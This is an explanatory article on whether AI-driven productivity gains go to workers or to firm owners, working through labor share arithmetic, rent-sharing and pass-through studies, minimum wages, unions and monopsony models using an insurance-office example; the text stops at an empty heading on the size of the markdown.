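# Will AI Productivity Gains Reach Workers or Concentrate in Firms?

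## What does it mean for a productivity gain to reach workers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a firm's productivity when it lets the firm produce more per hour of work. The income from the extra output can go to the firm's workers, to its owners, to its customers through lower prices, or to the companies that sell it the AI. Economists have long studied the same division for earlier sources of growth, such as new machines and patents, and most forecasts about AI rely on that older work.

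The evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks is fairly good. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports substantial gains in controlled studies but warns that they do not automatically bring higher wages, shorter hours or safer jobs. An employee who now finishes eight hours of work in six might get a raise, work a shorter day, be given more tasks or lose their job.

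### Output, pay and the labor share

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology* explains that the US government computes it by dividing real output (output adjusted for price changes) by the hours of everyone who works, including the self-employed. Better technology raises this ratio, but so do better training, better management and more equipment per person. The agency therefore also publishes total factor productivity, which compares output with all the inputs used to produce it. A firm that gets more out of each hour by spending heavily on servers can have fast growth in labor productivity and very little in total factor productivity. Much of the extra output then has to pay for the servers, leaving less to share.

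When economists divide output between workers and capital, they usually measure it as value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it spends on energy, materials and services from other firms. Suppose an insurance office has eleven employees, each of whom generates $150,000 of value added a year and is paid $90,000. The office's wage bill, meaning everything it pays its workers, is $990,000. Its labor share, the percentage of output that goes to workers, is 60%. The other $60,000 per worker is capital income, but the owners don't keep all of it, since some replaces worn-out equipment and some goes to lenders and the tax authorities.

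Part of the gain goes to the AI supplier before this division starts. A monthly fee for an AI service pays for a purchased service, so it is subtracted from the office's value added and counted in the supplier's. If the tool lets each employee bring in $15,000 more and the supplier charges $5,000 per employee, the office has only $10,000 per employee to divide.

"Wage" here covers more than the paycheck. In the technical notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release, labor compensation includes salaries, employers' contributions to benefit plans and the taxes employers pay on their staff. Nobody can directly observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work, so the bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. The labor share does not distinguish among workers, so a bonus for the chief executive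 increases it as much as a raise of the same total for the cleaners.

Rent, in economics, is income above the minimum needed to keep a worker in a job or capital in a business. If one of the insurance clerks earns $90,000 and could earn $80,000 in the best alternative job (the clerk's outside option), $10,000 of the clerk's pay is rent. Investors who would leave their money in the office for a 7% return but receive 12% also collect rent. Rent is the part of income that people can fight over, because whoever loses some of it still has no reason to leave. When a firm pays part of its rents to its staff as higher wages, economists call it rent sharing.

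### How a wage can rise while the labor share falls

By definition, the average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker. Autor and Kausik (2026) build their analysis on this identity in *Resolving the automation paradox*. At the insurance office, the labor share is 60% and output per worker is $150,000, so the average wage is $90,000.

If the labor share drops to 55% while output per worker stays the same, the average wage falls from $90,000 to $82,500. Output per worker has to rise 9.1%, to about $163,600, to keep the wage at $90,000. This break-even growth rate is the old share divided by the new one, minus one (60/55 − 1 = 0.091). If output per worker grows by 20%, to $180,000, the average wage rises 10%, to $99,000, while capital income per worker rises 35%, from $60,000 to $81,000. If output per worker grows by only 5%, the average wage falls to about $86,600.

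Workers can be better off while getting a smaller share of what their firm produces, and this happened to the average American worker in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in the December edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour rose 2.4% over the four quarters to the third quarter, while average hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation. The labor share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The gap between the two growth rates doesn't exactly match the change in the share, because the bureau adjusts pay by consumer prices and output by the prices businesses charge.) Marketplace's headline *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) is accurate, but pay did rise. These figures cover every cause of productivity growth, so they don't measure the effect of AI.

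Real wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the changes that shrank the share also raised output by more than enough to make up for it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which presents a theoretical model of AI, finds that wages rise but output rises faster over a middle range of assumptions about how easily firms can swap AI for labor. Both results depend on competitive markets. Autor and Kausik note that if the share falls because owners have gained market power, they would expect wages to fall too.

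### The routes from a gain to a worker

If AI let everyone in the insurance office do 10% more per hour, the obvious way for the staff to benefit would be higher pay. They could also benefit in at least five other ways, most of which do not show up in the average wage.

The office could hire. If faster processing wins it new customers and it takes on two more people at $90,000 each, the wage bill rises by $180,000 although nobody has had a raise. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in US tax records by comparing firms whose first patent application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose first application it initially rejected. Winning a valuable patent raised average pay by about 6% and the number of employees by about 22%, so most of the growth in the wage bill came from hiring. But a job is worth less than its salary to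 the person who takes it, since someone who leaves an $85,000 job for a $90,000 one gains only $5,000 a year.

Because ten people can now do the work of eleven, the office could instead let one person go and serve the same customers. The wage bill would fall from $990,000 to $900,000, capital income would rise from $660,000 to $750,000, and the labor share would drop to 54.5%, even though the average wage in the office would not change.

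Shorter hours are a third way for the gain to reach workers. With 10% more output per hour, a 40-hour week can shrink to about 36 hours and 20 minutes with no loss of output. If annual pay stays at $90,000, the staff have taken the entire gain as free time, and the owners' income is unchanged. The labor share is still 60%, so someone looking only at that number would miss the gain.

Workers are customers too, and lower prices make their pay go further whether or not their own employer uses AI.

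Some workers also own shares, so they gain when profits rise. Stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Federal Reserve data reported in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), but most families would still gain little this way. Only about a fifth of families own stocks directly, and their typical holding is $30,000, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026). Many more families own shares through retirement accounts, but the direct figure gives a sense of scale. If AI pushed share prices up by 20%, a $30,000 holding would gain $6,000 once, while a 10% raise on a $90,000 salary would be worth $9,000 every year.

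Finally, the gain can reach workers through the government, which can tax it and put the money into services, cash payments or an investment fund. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which puts its oil profits into a state-owned fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Workers could then receive much of the gain even if the labor share fell a long way, though they would depend on voters and politicians for it instead of on an employer.

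### From an elasticity to cents per dollar

Most research on pay and productivity reports a pass-through elasticity: the percentage change in wages that follows a 1% change in productivity. An elasticity of 0.1 means that when productivity rises 10%, wages rise 1%. This is convenient for statisticians and misleading for everybody else, since 1% of a wage and 1% of output are different amounts of money. What a worker would like to know is how many cents of each extra dollar arrive as pay. To get that, multiply the elasticity by the labor share:

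cents per extra dollar = elasticity × labor share × 100

Workers' share of the dollar gain equals the elasticity of wages with respect to productivity times the labor share. The raise in dollars is the elasticity times the percentage gain in productivity times the wage, and the gain in dollars is the same percentage times output per worker. Dividing the raise by the gain cancels the percentage and leaves the elasticity times the ratio of the wage to output per worker, and that ratio is the labor share.

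At the insurance office, a 10% gain is worth $15,000 per worker. With an elasticity of 0.1, each worker gets a 1% raise, or $900, which is 6 cents of each extra dollar. With an elasticity of 1, each gets a 10% raise, or $9,000, which is 60 cents of each extra dollar.

| Elasticity | Raise per worker | Cents per extra dollar | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | $900 | 6 | 55.1% |
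| 0.35 | $3,150 | 21 | 56.5% |
| 1 | $9,000 | 60 | 60% |
| 1.67 | $15,000 | 100 | 63.6% |

An elasticity of 1 is full pass-through in the sense that pay rises by the same percentage as productivity. The owners still collect 40 cents of each new dollar, the same share as before. An elasticity below 1 lowers the labor share.

The patent study by Kline and colleagues can be used to check the formula because it reports both an elasticity and an estimate in cents per dollar. A valuable patent raised a firm's surplus, defined as its wage bill plus its operating earnings, by about $12,400 per worker per year and pay by about $3,700, or roughly 30 cents per dollar. The study's formal estimate is 29 cents. Workers at these firms received on average $57,000 out of a surplus of $67,000 per worker, or 85%, and multiplying that share by the study's elasticity of 0.35 also gives 30 cents.

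The share in that check is 85% because it is measured against surplus, which is smaller than value added. Value added at the same firms rose by about $16,000 per worker, so the same $3,700 raise is 23 cents per dollar of value added. Two studies can therefore report quite different cents per dollar even if they find the same change in pay. The formula also counts only raises, so it leaves out the 22% increase in staff. It would leave out shorter hours too if a study tracked annual pay per worker.

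### Who "firms" are

When gains concentrate in firms, they go to the people who own those firms. A company that earns an extra million dollars either pays it out to its owners or keeps it, which should make their shares worth more. Some people are both workers and owners, such as a clerk with a retirement account or a founder who draws a salary, but ownership is unequal. The richest 1% of US households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about $55 trillion and nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). The main cause of the recent increase was three years of rising share prices. The 31.7% figure includes houses and savings accounts. The affluent keep a larger share of their wealth in stocks, so ownership of companies is even more concentrated.

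### What decides the split

Whether the insurance clerks get closer to 6 cents or 60 depends on several things the accounting does not settle. It depends on whether they could leave for a job that pays as well, and on how much it would cost the office to replace them. It also matters whether the office alone has the tool or every insurer in town bought it in the same month and started bidding for the same clerks, and whether the AI processes claims in place of the clerks or helps them work faster. Other factors are whether customers can switch to a cheaper rival, which would force the office to cut its prices, and whether the office can switch to a cheaper AI supplier. Finally, it depends on how much the government taxes what the owners keep, and on whom it spends the money.

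## When a single firm becomes more productive, how much more do its workers earn?

Suppose the insurance office gets its AI tool and no other insurer in town has one. In a perfectly competitive labor market, the clerks' pay would stay the same, because the office could hire all the clerks it wanted at the going wage. In practice, firms do pay more when they become more productive, though usually not much more. *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market* (Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler, 2019) puts the typical estimate of the pass-through elasticity between 0.05 and 0.20. At that rate, a 10% productivity gain, worth $15,000 per clerk, would raise each clerk's pay by $450 to $1,800. Kline and colleagues found a much larger share, about 30 cents of each extra dollar, in their patent study of small American firms.

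### Why a simple comparison of firms misleads

More productive firms do pay more, but part of the reason is that they hire better workers, who would earn more anywhere. Early researchers could not see this, since they had only each firm's average wage. Later ones could follow individual workers from year to year, and their estimates came out lower. Card, Cardoso, Heining and Kline surveyed this literature in 2018, and Kline and colleagues sort a selection of its estimates by method:

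| What the researchers related | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Profits and wages in whole industries | 0.06 (US), 0.14 (Canada) |
| A firm's profits and its average wage | 0.16 (US), 0.22 (Canada), 0.29 (UK) |
| A firm's profits and the wages of individual workers | 0.05 to 0.16 (Italy, Portugal, Denmark) |

Both ends of the range in the bottom row come from one Portuguese study, which found 0.16 when comparing firms with one another and 0.05 when following workers who stayed at one firm as its performance changed. *Do Workers Share in Firm Success?* (Allan and Maré, 2021) estimates that 35% to 50% of the link between a firm's performance and its pay in New Zealand arises because skilled workers tend to end up at successful firms.

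Following the same people over time deals with that problem but leaves others. If every insurer in town has a good year, the office's profits rise and rivals offer its clerks higher wages. The clerks then get a raise because of competition for their labor, but it looks like profit sharing, so the estimate comes out too high. The estimate can also come out too low, because a popular new manager may raise output while making people willing to work there for less. Firms also tend to shield their staff from temporary ups and downs. Allan and Maré cite Italian research in which firms fully protected wages from passing shocks but only partly from lasting ones, so a one-year change in profits is a poor guide to how a permanent improvement would affect pay.

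Researchers can avoid all these problems by finding a firm-specific shock, an event that changes one firm's fortunes, is unrelated to who works there, and does not affect its rivals.

### Patents, export markets and Danish productivity records

The patent decisions that Kline and colleagues studied come close to a shock that affects a single firm. The researchers compared only firms that applied in the same year and whose applications went to the same group of specialist examiners. Successful and unsuccessful applicants had been on similar paths before the decision, and approvals did not cluster by place or industry, so the gap that opened between the two groups afterwards is a fair measure of the effect of approval.

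Most patents are worth little, so the researchers used stock-market reactions to listed companies' patents to predict which applications in their own sample were valuable. Approval raised productivity and pay at firms whose applications were in the top fifth by predicted value and had no detectable effect at the others. If the successful applicants had just been better firms, pay should also have risen at those whose low-value applications were approved.

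The estimate of 29 cents per dollar of surplus is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 57 cents. The firms are also unusual because the median one had 17 employees and every firm was applying for a patent for the first time.

Garin and Silvério (2018), in *How Responsive are Wages to Demand within the Firm?*, compared Portuguese firms that exported the same product to different countries before the recession of 2008 and 2009. For example, one firm might have sold mostly to Spain and another mostly to Germany. When the recession hit, the two countries cut their purchases of that product by different amounts, and the exporters could not have known in advance which would cut more. Over the next five years, the firms whose customers cut their purchases less sold more and hired more, while nothing changed at their closest rivals. A 10% increase in output raised the hourly wages of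 people already on the payroll in 2008 by 1.5%.

That is a wage elasticity of 0.15 with respect to output. The luckier firms also hired more workers, so output per worker rose by less than 10%, and the elasticity with respect to productivity must be somewhat higher.

The average hides a sharp division between industries. Garin and Silvério found an effect only in industries where workers seldom leave, and none where turnover is high. They explain it with a simple model in which a worker's wage has two parts:

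wage = outside option + worker's bargaining share × firm's cost of replacing the worker

When only one firm becomes more productive, its workers' outside option doesn't change. The gain can raise their wages only by making them more costly to replace, for example because training a newcomer takes time away from a busier production line. If any experienced clerk from another insurer could replace a clerk at the office within a week, the model predicts that the office's AI tool will barely raise wages, however profitable it is.

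Patents and export orders affect only some firms. In *Heterogeneous Passthrough from TFP to Wages*, Chan, Salgado and Xu (2021) studied the whole Danish private sector. They estimated each firm's total factor productivity from its accounts, adjusting for the quality of its workers, and treated unexpected changes as shocks. This method relies more on statistical modeling than studies of patent decisions do, but it captures falls in productivity as well as rises. The average elasticity of hourly wages with respect to firm productivity is 0.08, and wage changes that follow a lasting shock persist for at least four years.

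Danish wages respond about twice as strongly to negative productivity shocks as to positive ones. A fall in a firm's productivity of one standard deviation lowers a full-time worker's pay by about $1,580 a year, and a rise of the same size raises it by about $840. The published figures imply that one standard deviation is roughly 22%, so a firm whose productivity rises that much pays its workers about 1.4% more. An AI tool that works is a positive shock, so $840 is the relevant figure. In recessions, positive shocks had essentially no effect on pay, while negative ones lowered it almost as much as usual.

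Most earlier researchers had looked only at people who stayed in their jobs. If Chan and colleagues had done the same, they would have concluded the opposite, that good shocks matter more. Workers are much more likely to leave after a bad shock, so a sample of those who stayed misses many of the people affected. To correct for this, the researchers used information about each worker's spouse and the spouse's employer to predict who would stay. A husband's job affects whether his wife will move, but should not affect how her employer shares its gains.

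The OECD paper *The firm-level link between productivity dispersion and wage inequality* compared firms in 13 mostly rich countries between 1995 and 2017. After adjusting for workers' education, age and other characteristics, it found that about 15% of the productivity gap between two firms shows up as a gap in pay. This is close to the Portuguese export estimate, but it comes from comparing different firms, so it does not show how pay changes when one firm becomes more productive.

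### How 0.1 and 30 cents can both be right

Part of the gap between an elasticity near 0.1 and a share of 30 cents per dollar arises because the first compares percentage changes and the second compares dollar amounts. At the patent firms' average pay, an elasticity of 0.1 equals 8.5 cents per dollar if it is measured against surplus and about 5 cents if it is measured against value added, which averaged $116,000 per worker.

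Converting units turns 0.1 into 8.5 cents, which closes only part of the gap. The rest is a real difference in the estimates, since the patent firms have an elasticity of 0.35 with respect to surplus and 0.47 with respect to value added. Some of that difference comes from the method. When Kline and colleagues ignored the patent decisions and related pay to value added in the same firms, they got 0.15, in line with most other research. They got 0.47 only when they isolated the change in value added that came from the patent. Garin and Silvério also found a much larger effect when they used export shocks than when they used ordinary correlations. This suggests that studies relying on year-to-year fluctuations understate how much a lasting gain raises pay.

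Chance may explain some of it too. The low end of the patent study's confidence interval, 10 cents per dollar of surplus, corresponds to an elasticity of only about 0.12.

| Study | Firms | Elasticity | Cents per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kline and colleagues | US firms with a valuable first patent | 0.47 | 23 |
| Garin and Silvério | Portuguese exporters after 2008 | 0.15 | about 9 |
| OECD | 13 countries, comparing firms | about 0.15 | about 9 |
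| Allan and Maré | New Zealand | 0.12 to 0.19 | 5 |
| Chan and colleagues | Danish private sector | 0.08 | 5 at most |

The cents in the table are per dollar of value added. Kline and colleagues and Allan and Maré calculated theirs directly. The Portuguese and OECD figures are based on an assumed labor share of 60%, and the Danish one on 65%, the share in Denmark's corporate sector in 2014. Allan and Maré also measured pay against quasi-rents, the value added that remains after subtracting the cost of capital and the pay workers could get elsewhere. On that narrower measure, New Zealand's workers receive 8 cents per dollar.

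For an ordinary firm that starts using AI before its rivals do, 5 to 10 cents is a better guess than 23. A patent gives a company a legal monopoly for years, and the people who developed the invention are hard to replace. An office that subscribes to an AI service has no such monopoly, and its workers are easier to replace. A company that builds its own system around knowledge that only its staff have might be more like the patent firms.

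Lamadon and colleagues used US tax records for 2001 to 2015 to study how workers and firms split existing rents, which is a different question from how a firm divides its next dollar. They start from the premise that people care about more than pay, such as a short commute or flexible hours. Since an employer can't tell how much each person values these things, it has to offer everyone in the same kind of job more money to attract a few more workers. For those who would have stayed anyway, the extra pay is a rent.

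"Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials, and Rent Sharing in the US Labor Market" estimates that American workers would, on average, give up 13% of their pay to keep their present job instead of taking the next best one. This is the worker's rent, and employers earn about as much in rent as their workers do. For a clerk on $90,000, that is $11,700 a year for the clerk and about the same for the employer. Workers can hold half of the rents in existing jobs and still get only a few cents of each new dollar the firm earns by becoming more productive. The clerk's rent comes from preferring this office to others, perhaps for its shorter commute, and a new AI tool doesn't change that preference. The clerk gets a raise only if the office has to pay more to attract the workers it needs to grow.

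### Which workers get the raise

At the patent firms, most of the money went to people who already worked there and were already well paid. Workers who had been with the firm since the year of the patent application earned about $7,800 (11%) more a year, or 61 cents per dollar of surplus. New hires started on the same pay as before. People who left did not earn more afterward, which suggests the patent had not simply advertised their talent to other employers.

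Several groups did better than the average:

- Men's pay rose by about $5,900 and women's average pay did not respond. Among people who had been there since the application, women did gain, by about $2,700, roughly a third of what the men got.
- Employees who had ever been named as inventors on a patent application gained about $16,900. Everyone else gained about $2,200.
- Pay rose by about $8,100 in the top quarter of each firm's earners and did not move in the other three quarters.
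- Company officers, mostly senior managers, gained enough to account for the entire rise in average pay.

The 30 cents went to more than just executives, despite what the last figure suggests. Kline and colleagues also ranked the workers who had been with the firm since the application by what they earned then. Pay rose by 6% to 8% throughout the top half, including the second-highest quarter, which had about nine people at a typical firm in the sample. The bottom half gained little or nothing.

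Their explanation is again the cost of replacing people. In their model the firm takes on new workers until the last one brings in just enough extra revenue to cover the entry wage plus the cost of recruiting and training. (Economists call that extra revenue the worker's marginal revenue product.) An experienced worker needs no training, so the firm is willing to pay that person more than a newcomer:

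experienced worker's wage − entry wage = θ × cost of recruiting and training a replacement

Here θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how readily experienced workers respond to outside offers. If a small raise is enough to keep many of them, θ is close to 1. If hardly anyone would leave, the firm has no reason to pay a premium. Kline and colleagues estimate θ at about 0.73, so if replacing a claims specialist would cost the office $10,000, the specialist would earn about $7,300 more than a new hire. A patent raises the premium because the firm starts to grow, and each extra recruit costs more to find and train when the firm is hiring faster relative to its size. The groups that got the largest raises also became the least likely to leave, which fits this account.

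European studies agree that senior workers gain more, but they agree less about other differences between workers. In Portugal, Garin and Silvério found significant raises only for people hired three or more years before the recession, though within that group the gains were spread widely across pay levels, skills, sexes and types of contract. In Denmark, Chan and colleagues found that workers who are older or have been with the firm longer gain more from good shocks and lose less from bad ones. They also found that large firms pass on less to workers than small firms do, which matters for AI if big companies are the first to profit from it.

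Dismissal law may explain part of the difference between Portugal and the United States. Firing people is expensive for Portuguese firms, and the exporters adjusted by hiring more or fewer workers without firing existing staff. This protects cleaners as well as engineers. The American patent firms can replace staff fairly freely, so only workers with hard-to-find skills have much bargaining power.

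### What minimum wages and unions do to the numbers

A low pass-through does not always mean that workers are doing badly. Without a minimum wage, a café might pay $14 an hour, but the law requires $16. A good season raises the wage it would choose to $15, so it still pays $16. A researcher would measure a pass-through of zero, although the staff earn more than they would without the law. The café is likely to respond to the good season by hiring, which does not show up in hourly wages.

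Bhuller, Delgado-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Wage-Setting Constraints and Firm Responses to Demand Shocks*, measured this effect in three countries. When a firm's value added rises by 10%, its wages rise by 0.72% in Colombia, 0.90% in Portugal and 1.92% in Norway. If labor's share of value added is 60%, higher wages account for about 4, 5 and 12 cents of each extra dollar of value added. Colombia and Portugal have minimum wages that are high relative to typical pay. Norway has no minimum wage, and its local unions negotiate with individual employers on top of sector-wide agreements.

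Countries differ in many ways, so the comparison within each country is more convincing. Firms that paid close to the minimum wage, or had to follow a collective agreement, had elasticities 34% to 48% smaller than other firms. In Portugal, after the minimum wage rose to the level a firm was paying, the firm's wages responded less to changes in demand than they had before. Strong local unions in Norway had a similar effect, perhaps because they had already secured pay above what firms would have offered.

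The OECD researchers found the same pattern across their 13 countries. Pass-through is smaller where minimum wages are higher and where unions bargain for entire sectors, and larger where people rarely change jobs. They warn against treating pass-through as a measure of workers' bargaining strength. If a strong union wins the same percentage raise at every firm in an industry, the percentage pay gap between productive and unproductive firms stays the same, so a method that measures only that gap would miss the whole raise. The insurance clerks could do well under a sector-wide agreement and still earn nothing extra for working at the one office that has the AI tool.

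### Has rent sharing declined?

The British evidence for a decline is fairly strong. Bell, Bukowski and Machin (2024), in *The decline in rent sharing*, followed the 300 largest listed companies in Britain for 35 years. Like Kline and colleagues, they used patents to isolate firm-specific gains, which they measured by the jump in a company's share price that came with its patents. Wages responded significantly less to these gains after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s.

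haskelecon's *The end of rent sharing in the UK* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that the central estimate of pass-through from value added fell from about 25% before 1999 to below 10% afterwards. Pass-through from profits fell from about 7% to below 1%, and neither of the later figures is distinguishable from zero. A post on the LSE blog about an earlier version of the research reports that the elasticity of wages with respect to profits fell from 0.043 in 1983–2000 to 0.012 in 2001–2016. These elasticities look tiny because profits vary much more than wages. At the insurance office, where capital income is $60,000 per worker, they mean that wages rise by about 6 cents and 2 cents per extra dollar of profit.

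Studies have found similar declines in rent sharing elsewhere. Bell and colleagues found one in industry data for the United States and the European Union. Rebuilding Macroeconomics, a British research program, published estimates showing that rent sharing in manufacturing was lower after 2008 than in 2000–08 in almost all of the twelve European countries covered. Allan and Maré cite studies that found declines in American industries between 1958 and 2011 and in Australian firms after 2012.

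New Zealand is an exception. Pass-through there dipped during the financial crisis and then returned to about its earlier level, with no long-run fall up to 2018. The American patent study is also hard to reconcile with a general collapse, because its firms applied for their patents between 2000 and 2010, when rent sharing at large British companies had already shrunk. The decline may have happened mainly at large corporations. Bell and colleagues found in an earlier version of their paper that it was steepest at firms with the most power to raise their prices, which presumably had the most to share.

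One explanation is that executives changed their views on whom a company should serve. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied firms where a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. Within five years, workers' earnings at American listed companies were 6% lower than at comparable firms, and the labor share was 5 percentage points lower. In Denmark, earnings were 3% lower and the labor share was 3 percentage points lower. The new executives did not increase output, investment or employment, and profits rose because the firms spent less on pay.

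Boards might hire a business graduate because labor costs are a problem, in which case the executive is not the cause. But the results held up when Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at firms where the previous chief executive had retired or died, and when they looked at American boards that happened to include more directors with business degrees and were therefore more likely to choose a chief executive with one. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether business schools change people's attitudes or attract people who already hold them.

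Their most direct test of rent sharing used Danish exporters. When foreign demand raised value added per worker by 10%, executives without a business degree raised wages by 1.7%, or about 11 cents per extra dollar of value added at Denmark's labor share. The estimate for executives with a business degree was zero, and it is precise enough to rule out more than a small increase. An insurance clerk earning $90,000 would get a raise of about $1,500 from the first kind of executive and none from the second. When exports fell, the two kinds behaved alike, probably because cutting wages is difficult for anyone. That seems at odds with the large wage losses that Chan and colleagues found after bad shocks in Denmark, though their figures also account for the people who leave.

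Between the 1980s and the late 2010s, the share of employees at American listed companies who worked for a firm run by a business graduate rose from 35% to 55%. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that this increase explains about 20% of the fall in the US labor share since 1980, and 7% of the fall in Denmark, where the increase was smaller. They regard these as lower bounds, because the same ideas about shareholders and cost cutting also spread to executives who never went to business school.

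## What lets an employer keep part of the gain, and does AI strengthen that power?

Employers can keep part of a productivity gain because they have some power over pay, which economists call monopsony. Joan Robinson introduced the word in 1933 for a market with a single buyer, and for decades most economists thought monopsony mattered only in unusual places such as company towns. Today they use the word for the power of any employer that could cut pay a little without losing all its workers, which probably describes most employers.

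Researchers measure this power with φ (phi), the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, which is the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows when that firm alone raises pay by 1%. If φ is 4, a firm that cuts pay by 1% loses 4% of its staff. Under perfect competition φ is infinite, because everyone leaves after even the smallest cut. The lower φ is, the more power the employer has. In their survey of the research, *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) regard a φ below about 10 as meaningful power.

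### Why workers stay after a pay cut

Suppose the insurance office cuts its clerks' pay by 1% and no other employer does. Some clerks will stay because there are few other insurers to work for. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) gives a formula for φ, the elasticity of labor supply to a single firm, in a town with several large employers. It is the elasticity of labor supply to the local market divided by the firm's share of that market's workers. If a 1% raise by every insurer in town would draw 1% more people into the work, and the office employs a quarter of the clerks, φ is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. If the office were the only insurer, φ would be 1.

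Other clerks will stay because they don't know of a better job. People hear about only some of the openings that would suit them, and looking for more takes time. Caldwell and colleagues describe an experiment in which some drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber received 10% to 50% more per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for its rival Lyft responded significantly more to the offer.

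Other workers will stay because they like their job better than the alternatives, an attachment that Lamadon and colleagues valued at 13% of pay. This attachment gives an employer power even in a city with hundreds of rivals that advertise every opening. Caldwell and colleagues think it is probably the largest source of monopsony power.

### How the office chooses its wage

Suppose one more clerk brings the office an extra $112,500 a year. This is the clerk's marginal revenue product, p. It is lower than the $150,000 of value added per clerk because part of that value added pays for computers and buildings. Suppose also that 100 clerks would work there for $90,000 a year each and that φ is 4 at every wage.

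| Salary | Clerks who will work there | Office's gain per clerk | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 62 | $32,500 | $2.03 million |
| $85,000 | 80 | $27,500 | $2.19 million |
| $90,000 | 100 | $22,500 | $2.25 million |
| $95,000 | 124 | $17,500 | $2.17 million |
| $100,000 | 152 | $12,500 | $1.91 million |
| $112,500 | 244 | $0 | $0 |

The office makes the most profit when it pays clerks $90,000. A 1% raise would cost it $900 for each of its 100 clerks, or $90,000 in total. The raise would also attract four more clerks, each worth $22,500 more than they are paid, so the office would gain the same $90,000. A raise would increase profit if the salary were lower and reduce it if the salary were higher.

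Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, sets out the general case. (Kline also worked on the patent study.) If F(w) people will work for the firm at wage w, its profit is F(w) × (p − w). When the firm raises the wage by a dollar, it gains f(w) extra workers, who bring in p − w each, and it pays one more dollar to each of the F(w) workers it already has. At the most profitable wage the two amounts are equal:

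f(w) × (p − w) = F(w)

Since φ is the percentage change in F for a 1% change in w, it equals w × f(w) / F(w). Substituting this into the equation gives φ × (p − w) = w, and solving for the wage gives:

w = p × φ / (1 + φ)

With φ = 4, the wage is 80% of p. The markdown, the share of p that the worker does not receive, is 1/(1 + φ), or 20%. Many economists instead divide the gap between p and the wage by the wage, which gives 1/φ, or 25%. That is how much pay would rise if the employer lost its power and nothing else changed.

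### Why a raise is a sign of employer power

In a perfectly competitive market, a gain at one firm would not raise its wages. The office has to pay more only if φ is finite, because it then needs a higher wage to attract people who would otherwise work elsewhere. A firm may therefore share its gains even if its workers have no bargaining strength. *Monopsony with Dynamic Wage Contracts* (Talesara and Wickard, 2026) similarly argues that if wages respond to one firm's fortunes, there is no single market wage, so firms have some power to set pay.

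A union can also win its members part of a firm's gain, so some pass-through reflects workers' bargaining power. But the office in this example has no union, and it raises pay because doing so is profitable.

Raising salaries after a productivity gain costs the owners almost nothing. Suppose an AI tool increases p by 1%, which is $1,125 per clerk or $112,500 for the office. The best salary rises to $90,900, a raise of $900 per clerk. The office's total gain still rises by slightly more than $112,500. The raises cost $90,000, but the higher salary attracts four new clerks, who bring in about that much after their own salaries. Kline shows that this holds for any small gain in productivity. Profits therefore grow faster than productivity. At the office, a 1% gain in p raises the total gain by about 5%.

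### What pass-through reveals about the markdown

In that example pay rose by 1% when productivity rose by 1%, a pass-through elasticity of 1. The formula w = p × φ/(1 + φ) always gives this result if φ stays the same, because the wage is then a fixed fraction of p. Yet most of the studies of single firms found elasticities of 0.05 to 0.20. Kline explains the difference by letting φ change as the wage rises:

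pass-through elasticity = (1 + φ) / (1 + φ − s)

Here s is the percentage change in φ when the wage rises by 1%, and it is usually negative. A firm that already employs most of the clerks who would ever consider working there can't attract many more with another raise, so φ falls as pay goes up. The employer has more power at the higher wage, so it takes a larger markdown and passes on less of the gain. If φ is 4 and s is −5, the elasticity is 5/10, or 0.5.

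For pay to rise by only 0.1% with each 1% rise in p, s would have to be −45. Suppose p at the office rises by 10%, to $123,750, and pay rises by only 1%, to $90,900. For that to be the most profitable salary, φ must have fallen from 4 to about 2.8. It is hard to believe that a $900 raise would make clerks so much less willing to move.

Part of the puzzle comes from what researchers measure. Many relate pay to a firm's total value added, which also grows when the firm hires. If φ is constant, Kline's version of the model predicts that the elasticity of pay with respect to total value added is 1/(1 + φ). With φ = 4 that is 0.2, not far from the estimates. The puzzle remains for studies that measure productivity per worker.

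The pass-through elasticity alone does not determine the markdown. Suppose φ is 4 and s is −5 in one office, while φ is 9 and s is −10 in another. Both offices have a pass-through elasticity of 0.5, but the markdown is 20% in the first and 10% in the second.

Kline proves that this problem is general. The pass-through elasticity, ρ, describes how the ratio of wages to productivity changes as wages rise. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, the ratio falls by 1% whenever wages rise by 1%. Anyone who wants to know the level of the ratio has to add up these changes from some starting point, and pass-through gives no information about the starting point. For a constant ρ the solution is:

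w / p = C × w^(1 − 1/ρ)

where C can be any positive number that keeps the wage below p. A firm that passes on 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar could therefore be paying its workers nearly everything they produce or much less.

To find the markdown, researchers also need to know how many workers a firm gains when it raises pay. They measure this with φ, the percentage growth in staff divided by the percentage growth in pay. At the firms with valuable patents, staff grew by about 22% and pay by about 6%, so φ was roughly 3.7 and the markdown roughly 21%. These estimates are rough because a growing firm also spends more on recruiting. That spending would have attracted some of the new staff without the higher pay, so the true φ would be lower.

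### How large the markdown is

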